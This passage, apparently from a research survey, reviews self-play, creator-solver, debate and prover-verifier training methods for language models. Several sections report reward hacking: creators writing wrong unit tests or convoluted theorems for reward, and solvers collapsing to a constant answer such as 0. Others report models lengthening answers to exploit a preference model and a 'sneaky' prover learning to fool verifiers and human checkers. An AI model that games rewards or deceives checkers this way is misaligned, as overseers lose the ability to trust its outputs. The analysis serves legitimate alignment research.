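Making every prompt harder in advance didn't help, which supports the idea that difficulty has to suit the solver. eva's lead over fixed prompts was half a point, about the same as the uncertainty measured by repeating the tests. The tutor's lead of 1.5 points was well above that uncertainty, though repeating the tests doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Kim and colleagues also found that adding requirements to every prompt, or to prompts chosen at random, worked less well than adding them only where the tutor detected no difference.

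These tests suit the tutor particularly well because they measure how many requirements a model can satisfy at once, and the tutor trains that skill by adding requirements. They are less informative about requests where a good response is harder to define as a list of requirements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) points out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Its method, Dynalize, changes the reward rather than the prompts. It looks for signs of reward hacking during training and adds a penalty for each kind it finds. A reward model still supplies the main score. The test tasks are counselling and creative writing. *J-Zero* (2026) combines the two approaches by evolving the judge together with the creator and the solver, starting from no data.

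## Why task generators degenerate, and what prevents it

Kuba and colleagues rewarded the creator model when the solver failed, and it eventually generated a request for a submarine that runs on a scuba tank. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so it is hard to measure how much such a task harms training. The best evidence on how creators go wrong comes from mathematics, programming and formal proof, where a program can check the answers.

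Reversing the reward, so that the creator is rewarded only when the solver succeeds, tends to produce trivial tasks, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out. Many methods therefore reward tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time. But such a task can still be useless if it has no definite answer, nearly repeats an earlier one, or is needlessly convoluted. The solver's training can also go wrong if its reward measures only whether its answers agree with each other.

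### Voting in place of an answer key

Chen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems, with no example problems. The model writes a question and then answers it $N=4$ times. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, so the solver earns 1 for each answer that matches it and 0 for any other. If $m$ of the answers match, the creator's reward is

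$$R_{\text{creator}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1<m<N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The creator receives no reward if all four answers agree, which suggests the question is too easy, or if all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

In programming, testing a solution is easier than writing one, so the creator supplies five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, and the creator's reward is 1 if that fraction is neither 0 nor 1. This rule can reward the creator for bad tests. A correct program passes all five tests if they are correct, which gives the creator no reward, but if one test expects the wrong output, the program passes only the other four and the creator gets full reward.

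The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Solver rewarded only for correct format | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Creator never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Creator updated every five steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

On linear equations, learning the answer format accounted for about 70% of the gain. Training the creator added 1 to 5 points, while the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues report each run's best test score within 100 steps, so their table would not show a later decline.

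In one of Chen and colleagues' sample problems, from step 20, the creator generated 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver dropped the fraction from 384 ÷ 104 and answered 235, when the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the solver's answers contain the same error, majority voting rewards it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors the model makes consistently.

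### How agreement turns into collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same voting reward in longer runs on existing mathematics problems. At first, their 7-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. That behaviour maximises the reward, because identical answers always form a majority.

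*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It earned full reward both times because all its attempts on each question agreed.

Voting works at first because its mistakes are scattered. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step sums the gradients from many prompts, so wrong labels do lasting damage only if they push the model in a common direction. They used cosine similarity to compare the expected update under various rewards with the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, although sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

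| Reward | Wrong labels | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied more often | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |

Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error. Even before any collapse, the model learned more from correct labels than from labels chosen by voting. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answer on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with correct ones.

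According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. A creator rewarded for hard questions will therefore tend to choose the ones where majority voting is least reliable.

### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested two safeguards separately: a gate, which decides which tasks enter training, and grounding, which ties the reward to a known correct answer. Their experiments follow the design of *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model both sets and solves tasks and an outside environment provides feedback.

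In Pu and colleagues' version, the creator writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The gate runs the program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. A grounded solver earns its reward by predicting that output. An ungrounded solver answers 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that match it. The creator's reward rises with the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the creator claimed.

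Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where each valid program produces exactly one whole number. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Gate | Creator's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
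| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, solvers learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it, regardless of the reward. Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed because they converged on answers that matched each other but were wrong. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to 1 and their accuracy was close to 0. Grounded solvers collapsed because the training pool filled with programs that had no stable answer to learn, since their output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed.

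In the artificial language, which can't produce such programs, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. That test had only 150 questions, so the gains with the gate are barely larger than chance variation, though the two collapses are much too large to be chance.

Pu and colleagues also report that, when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python solver paradoxically collapsed faster with a grounded creator than with an ungrounded one. They suggest that the grounded creator's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. The effect may be specific to Python, because in the artificial language the run with the ungrounded creator ended up worse.

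They then let a fraction of the failing programs through the gate, using ungrounded rewards for both roles. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Accuracy on new problems was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. This collapse did not show in an average over several kinds of test, which remained slightly above its starting value.

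These thresholds are uncertain. Letting 5% through from the beginning did almost no harm, but when Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let 5% through, accuracy fell to 42.0% by step 450, compared with 67.4% under a strict gate. Results may therefore vary a good deal from run to run.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tried. The collapse Shafayat and colleagues observed suggests that this doesn't hold in general. The problems they trained on came from human competitions and already had definite answers, so a strict gate would have had little to remove, yet the model still learned to produce answers that agreed with each other. Pu and colleagues penalised departure from the reference model ten times as strongly as Shafayat and colleagues did, which may have helped keep their gated runs stable.

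The gate also can't keep a creator generating novel problems. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the creator's outputs qualified for the training pool. The solver kept learning from stored problems for a while and then stopped improving.

### Valid problems that teach little

A problem can pass any validity check and still be poor practice. Bailey and colleagues studied this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the creator writes a simpler, related one, and the solver attempts both eight times. If the solver proves the new theorem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the creator's reward for difficulty is

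$$R_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } s>0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not in the top 30\% of the batch}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The creator gets no reward for impossible theorems, and Lean accepts only correct proofs. Even so, a creator trained on this reward alone began writing long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had such conclusions, but eventually more than 80% of the creator's did, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving an "or" statement requires proving only one of its claims, so much of the difficulty probably lay in finding which one. The solver had more provable problems to train on than before, but they helped it less with the original theorems.

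Bailey and colleagues' remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem. The guide rates relevance to the unsolved theorem $r$ from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion $c$ from 0 to 4, and sets $d$ to 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and to 0 if not:

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\ge 3\\ r+(2-c)+(1-d) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{creator}}=R_{\text{solve}}\cdot R_{\text{guide}}$$

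Suppose the solver proves a plainly stated, relevant lemma in two of eight attempts, and a convoluted statement that joins unrelated claims with "or" in one of eight. On difficulty alone, the convoluted statement earns a higher reward (0.875 versus 0.75). If the guide rates the lemma's relevance at 4 and finds no other fault, the lemma scores $0.75\times7=5.25$ and the convoluted statement scores 0.

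The guide kept the problems about as short and simple as the originals, but it had a smaller effect on the number of theorems proved. Using fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the proportion of theorems proved would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, so this one is only just meaningful, although the version with the guide was ahead throughout training. They wrote the guide's rubric after inspecting a long trial run for flaws, so it targets failures they had already seen.

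Showing the creator an unsolved theorem mattered more than using the guide. Self-play without the guide still did clearly better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems, but self-play without the guide or the unsolved theorem did no better. A frozen creator did better than ordinary training but worse than a learning creator that saw an unsolved theorem, with or without the guide.

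Over about 200 rounds, the full method proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts per theorem. It also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved, though by then it had used about twice as many attempts.

The solver's behavior can also leave the creator without a useful reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, so the creator received almost no reward and self-play lost its advantage.

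*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 theorems but rewards the creator for usefulness, because equally hard theorems can differ in how much the solver learns from them. The creator earns more when training on its new theorem would change the solver in much the same way as training on a theorem the solver has already proved. The creator can see the proved theorem, and it learned to copy it. At one checkpoint, 77.5% of its eligible theorems were the original with the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut that to 1%. The corrected method matched the final result of a creator rewarded only for difficulty with 40% less computing time, but after the same number of rounds it had proved only 21 more theorems (2,031 versus 2,010).

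### What carries over to attackers and defenders

Alignment has no equivalent of Lean. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that even difficulty is poorly defined in open-ended tasks, because there is no reliable success rate to measure. For general requests, *J-Zero* relies on a judge, which it trains along with the creator and solver. When the judge was frozen, progress stopped after about three rounds, apparently because the judge could no longer tell good answers from better ones. When the judge kept learning, progress continued for all ten rounds, and the average score on open-ended tests reached 20.8 instead of 16.4. *G-Zero* (2026) uses no judge and trains the solver to prefer answers it wrote with a hint, but its results declined after two rounds in the same comparison.

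In attacker-defender games, the checks on rewritten prompts seem to serve as the gate. AdvGame's check is the closest to a gate, since it excludes unfaithful rewrites from training. Self-RedTeam only penalises the attacker for changing a seed's label, so the defender still trains on the altered prompt. If Pu and colleagues' result carries over, excluding bad prompts should protect the defender better than penalising the attacker for them. This is an inference, because Paulus and colleagues varied AdvGame's judge, attacker, averaged weights and training objective, but not its faithfulness check.

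These gates are also weaker than Python's. GPT-Red's validity check uses some ordinary programs, but AdvGame relies on a language model to decide whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, and a model could easily let through one bad prompt in twenty. Nobody has measured how many bad prompts these games can tolerate.

The link to ground truth is even weaker here, because the safety reward usually comes from a model. Wang and colleagues' Safety Self-Play, for example, uses a language model to judge how far an answer serves the harmful request and how seriously it breaks the rules. A judge that consistently overlooks one kind of harm makes the same mistake on many prompts, and Wilson and colleagues found that such errors don't cancel out. Their learned reward model still pointed in almost the right direction, but they tested it on mathematics, without an attacker looking for its mistakes.

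A defender isn't rewarded for agreeing with itself, so it should not collapse in quite the way Shafayat and colleagues' model did. Refusing everything is the nearest equivalent, because it also means giving the same response whatever the question.

Seed prompts probably help as Bailey and colleagues' unsolved theorems do, by tying each new task to something the developers want the model to handle. But they don't guarantee variety. AdvGRPO's attacker worked from seeds and still presented almost every request as research for a novel.

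Rising training rewards do not prove progress in either field. Shafayat and colleagues' model earned its highest rewards after it had stopped answering the questions. When the judge scored answers one at a time, AdvGame's defender also earned higher rewards but did worse on the tests.

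## Contests between answers

Some methods keep the prompts fixed and make answers compete, unlike attackers and creators, which supply a model with new prompts. In SPIN, a model competes with its previous version, and answers are judged against a dataset of good ones. In Nash learning from human feedback and SPPO, copies of a model compete for a judge's preference. In debate and prover-verifier games, models try to convince a weaker judge.

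Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used models far weaker than today's. They are better evidence of how the methods behave than of how much those methods would help now.

### SPIN: competing with the previous version

Training a model on example answers stops helping after a while, even when its own answers are still worse than the examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use that remaining difference as a training signal. (They are a different group from the one behind *Self-Questioning Language Models*.)

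In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers every prompt $x$ in the dataset. A new model then learns to prefer the dataset's answer $y$ to the current model's answer $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss, but nobody has to compare answers, because the dataset's answer is always treated as the better one. The reference model is the previous round's model, so it changes every round. The new model becomes the opponent in the next round.

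Training stops by itself if the model comes to match the data. The two answers then come from the same distribution, so no change to the model can favour one over the other on average. Because the loss is convex, any change that favours $y$ on some prompts and $y'$ on others raises the average loss, so the loss is lowest when the model stays as it is.

Chen and colleagues also derive what an ideal round would produce:

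$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the careful one appears 80% of the time in the data but 20% of the time in the model's outputs. With $\beta=1$, one ideal round raises the model's rate to 80%. With $\beta=2$, successive rounds raise it to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, so each round gains less than the one before.

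The experiments followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the UltraChat dataset, then applied SPIN using 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1 together. Further ordinary training on the dataset added less than 1 point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also had a higher average than a model trained with DPO on 62,000 comparisons rated by GPT-4.

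The main objection to SPIN is that it can't take a model beyond its data. If the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, the loss still treats the model's answer as the worse one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and suggest a target that changes over time, but they don't test one. They also describe the data as human, although OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues. The experiment therefore shows a small model catching up with a stronger model's answers rather than improving without outside help.

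### Preferences that form a circle

A contest for a judge's preference has no fixed target, so it has no ceiling of this kind. It can also represent preferences that a reward model can't. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a population can have circular preferences even when each person in it is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C as follows:

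- Group 1 ranks them C, A, B.
- Group 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Group 3 ranks them A, B, C.

Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The table shows the chance that a random person prefers the row's answer to the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
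| Each answer a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No set of scores can reproduce this table, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a score difference of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so adding the three differences would make A score 2.08 more than itself. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and they wrongly predict an even split for every pair.

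In a contest between two models, always giving the same answer is a losing strategy. If one model always answers A, its opponent can answer C and win two thirds of the comparisons. At the Nash equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time, so no opponent can win more than half of the comparisons.

The difference becomes clearer when the groups are slightly unequal. If Group 3 grows to 36% of people and the others shrink to 32% each, A gets the highest fitted score, so a model that only maximised that score would always answer A. At the equilibrium, the model would answer A 36% of the time, C 36% and B 28%. If Group 1 were the largest instead, the score-maximising model would switch entirely to C, while the equilibrium would shift only slightly. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the mixture better reflects a diverse population. However, the model chooses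 answers at random rather than matching them to the people who want them, so many users would still get an answer they like less.

Scores and win rates can disagree even when preferences don't form a circle. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the model must give the first answer twice as often as the second. A mixture of the first two answers then has an average score of 0.73, which is higher than the third answer's 0.69, but the third answer wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. A very good answer raises the average score a lot even if the model gives it only a third of the time, but it can win only the comparisons in which it appears.

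### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a person prefers the first. Averaging over prompts and answers gives the win rate of one language model against another, and the aim is to find

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

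The equilibrium in attacker-defender games concerns safe answers to every prompt. Cai and colleagues explain that here it means no other model can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In practice, the objective also penalizes both players for diverging from a reference model.

Simple self-play may never settle on this solution. In the circular example, if a model mostly answers A, the next model learns to answer C, the one after that learns to answer B, and the cycle then returns to A. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, slows this cycling by training the model against a blend of its current and initial versions. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the latest model approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. GPO's proof covers only the average of the models from every round.

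They tested different blends on summarising Reddit posts. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a large Google model, preferred the resulting models' summaries to those of the initial model and to those of a model trained by RLHF.

| Weight of the initial model in the opponent | Preferred to the initial model | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
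| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent worked much worse than training against one that improved. It produced the weakest model even when the models were tested against that fixed opponent, probably because the opponent soon became too easy to beat for the model to learn much from it.

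The evidence that a contest between answers improves on RLHF is weaker. Pure self-play only matched RLHF. The best blend led by 9.8 points, but the lead fell to 1.9 at the next setting, so some of the larger lead may be chance. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is better, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

### SPPO

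Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the same game into a simple loss. In each round, an answer should become more likely if it usually beats the current model's other answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2\right]$$

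Here $\hat P$ is the answer's estimated win rate against the current model $\pi_t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. An answer's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

DPO has no such target for individual answers. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer drops further. SPPO's loss separately raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

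Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts. The model wrote five answers to every prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them with one another. The researchers kept the strongest and weakest answers for training. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers.

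| Round | SPPO | DPO, repeated | IPO, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 |

After one round, the three methods were within a point of each other, but SPPO kept improving in later rounds while the other two stalled or declined. On Llama-3-8B, three rounds of SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

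These results don't show that circular preferences matter in practice. PairRM can produce them, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often it does. Repeated IPO also drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and, as they note, can in theory find the equilibrium. It still performed worst, so SPPO's loss probably matters more than the game it is derived from.

The experiments also differ from the theory. Wu and colleagues' proof, like GPO's, covers only the average model, but their experiments use the last model after three rounds. The proof also requires a small $\eta$ that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, whereas the experiments set it to 1,000. To reach its target, an answer that wins 70% of its comparisons would then have to become $e^{200}$ times as likely. A short run probably moves the model toward such targets but leaves it far from them.

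A more serious objection is that the contest can lead to reward hacking. PairRM is biased towards long answers, and three rounds of IPO made answers 65% longer. PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, although IPO did worse on AlpacaEval 2. SPPO's answers grew by 29%, about as much as DPO's, so length doesn't explain its lead over DPO.

Wu and colleagues reply that SPPO had not used up the useful signal in PairRM. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the finished model raised the win rate by another 3.6 points. That gain should have been smaller if the model had mainly learned to exploit PairRM's errors. But broader ability began to slip in the third round, when the average score on six other tests fell to 66.4 after rising from 65.7 to 66.8 in the first two.

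Later work has focused on these weaknesses. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO for taking the size of a preference at face value, and adjusts that size according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. Cai and colleagues list several newer methods, including INPO and COMAL, whose guarantees apply to the final model, not just to an average.

### Debate

A preference model can only reward what it is able to recognise. If a question is too hard for the judge, the more convincing answer may win even when it is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose making the models expose each other's errors. Two models receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides who gave the most true and useful information. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the two answers and $s$ the statements,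 the game is

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\Pr\big(\text{the judge picks player 1}\mid q,a,s\big)$$

Irving and colleagues propose training both debaters by self-play, which they expect to create a natural curriculum. Because people can't judge every debate, another model would learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a debater can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the prime numbers below a million. A judge who can test only one number can't check the total. But the rules can require the first debater to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and the opponent points to it. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the range to a single number, which the judge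 can test.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to short computations can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate with perfect play. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who checks a single answer can settle only NP questions, whose answers have short proofs.

Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. In the debate, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge sided with the honest player against all nine possible wrong digits on 88.9% of images. When the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start, the judge sided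 with the honest player on 74.4% of images.

This result supports the game but not the training method. The players found their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, not by learning. They also couldn't lie about the pixels, while a debater in an ordinary argument can misstate the evidence.

The main objection to debate is that a persuasive debater may beat a truthful one. Irving and colleagues raise this problem, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They reply that judges need only be good enough for honest arguments to win, and suggest using several judges, training them, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. They also concede that skilled debaters would learn to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm if they aren't.

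*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of early debate tests as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate didn't make people with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was misleading half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that training models only to be persuasive helped both human and model judges reach the right answer, which is the most direct evidence against the objection. But most of these tests asked about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, so the tests show little about cases where the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

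*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises the objection again, using model-written debates in which one plan fixes each speaker's evidence and conclusion and another controls the style of argument. If changing only the style changes the verdict, the judge is responding to presentation rather than the facts.

Another difficulty is that, in the original theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer, which no real model could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. This removes a theoretical obstacle, but it doesn't show that training would produce the honest strategy or that human judges would recognise it.

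### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to convince a much smaller model, to address a problem with rewarding only correct answers. A model trained with only that reward on school mathematics became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

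The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a small verifier, which scores them. The prover is one model with two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. The verifier learns from problems with known answers, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)\big]$$

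where $V$ is its score, $z^+$ is a correct solution to problem $x$ and $z^-$ a wrong one. An additional small term keeps the scores centred on zero. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}c\,v & \text{if } v>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the verifier's score minus the average for that batch of solutions. The sign $c$ is $+1$ if the solution suits the role, meaning correct for helpful and wrong for sneaky, and $-1$ if it doesn't. A convincing solution with $v=0.8$ therefore earns 0.8 in the right role and −0.8 in the wrong one, and any solution that scores below average earns −1.

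The reward prioritizes being convincing over suiting the role, and training worked less well with the order reversed. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles in the reversed version, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

Each round trains a verifier and then a prover, both from their original weights, and only the solutions carry over to later rounds. Each new verifier trains on a mixture that includes earlier provers' solutions, so it sees old tricks as well as new ones.

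In this design, the first verifier is trained only on the starting model's solutions, like a defender trained against a fixed attacker. Later verifiers get the same amount of training, but on solutions from provers that have learned to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the steps they needed to find convincing wrong solutions. The attacker-defender comparisons did not include such a test.

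The new provers generally needed more steps to fool later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no new prover fooled any verifier after the first within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power were easier to fool, and two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. This is good evidence that practice against a learning opponent can produce general resistance, at least when the verifier can learn of each mistake from known answers.

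The difference in size between the prover and verifier also matters. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and training became unstable. One with equal power didn't become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they note that poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

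People benefited too, although they took no part in the training. Across rounds, human checkers working under a time limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's. They were correct more often than the starting model's, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that the game also makes that prover better at deceiving people.

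The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its sharing weights with the sneaky prover. Training only for correctness gave higher accuracy, but they think this gap might be avoidable if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote its solution for the reader.

The main objection is that the method needs known answers, but people most need help with questions whose answers nobody can check. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear reasoning learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems nobody can check. They trained on a single set of fairly easy mathematics problems, so they couldn't test this.

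## Training on easy examples before hard ones

A curriculum can change only the order in which the model sees the training examples. It needs just a measure of difficulty and a schedule, not an opponent or a creator. A developer should be able to test it easily by training a second model on the same examples in random order. But most schedules also change something else, such as how often the model sees each example or which reference model it starts from, and these other changes may explain much of the reported benefit.

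### Measuring the difficulty of a preference pair

The simplest measure of a pair's difficulty is the difference in quality between its two answers. *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure in a method called Curri-DPO. Its datasets have four answers to each prompt, rated by GPT-4 or by people. The best answer is always the preferred one. It is paired with the worst answer in the first stage of DPO, the third best in the second, and the second best in the third. The differences should be easier for a model to learn when one answer is much better.

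Curri-DPO beat standard DPO by up to 7.5 percentage points in comparisons between models' answers. But Curri-DPO also trained on three preference pairs per prompt instead of one, and updated its reference model after each stage instead of keeping it fixed. Pattnaik and colleagues report that the extra pairs, their order and the reference updates all helped, so the gain isn't due to ordering alone.

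This measure ranks pairs only within a prompt. In the made-up example below, the last three columns give the difference in rating at each stage.

| | Ratings of the four answers | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9, 7, 6, 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 8, 7.5, 7, 6.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Prompt B's "easy" pair is closer in quality than prompt A's "hard" one, yet the model sees it two stages earlier.

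The gap in quality between two answers also doesn't measure how hard the prompt is. Two answers to a school equation can differ in quality as much as two answers to a research problem, even though the research problem is much harder. A two-dimensional curriculum therefore orders examples by both the complexity of the prompt and the gap between the answers. It can start with simple prompts whose answers clearly differ in quality and end with complex prompts whose answers are nearly equal. The developer still has to decide how to order the examples in between, because the two measures don't determine whether a simple prompt with close answers is harder than a complex prompt with very different ones.

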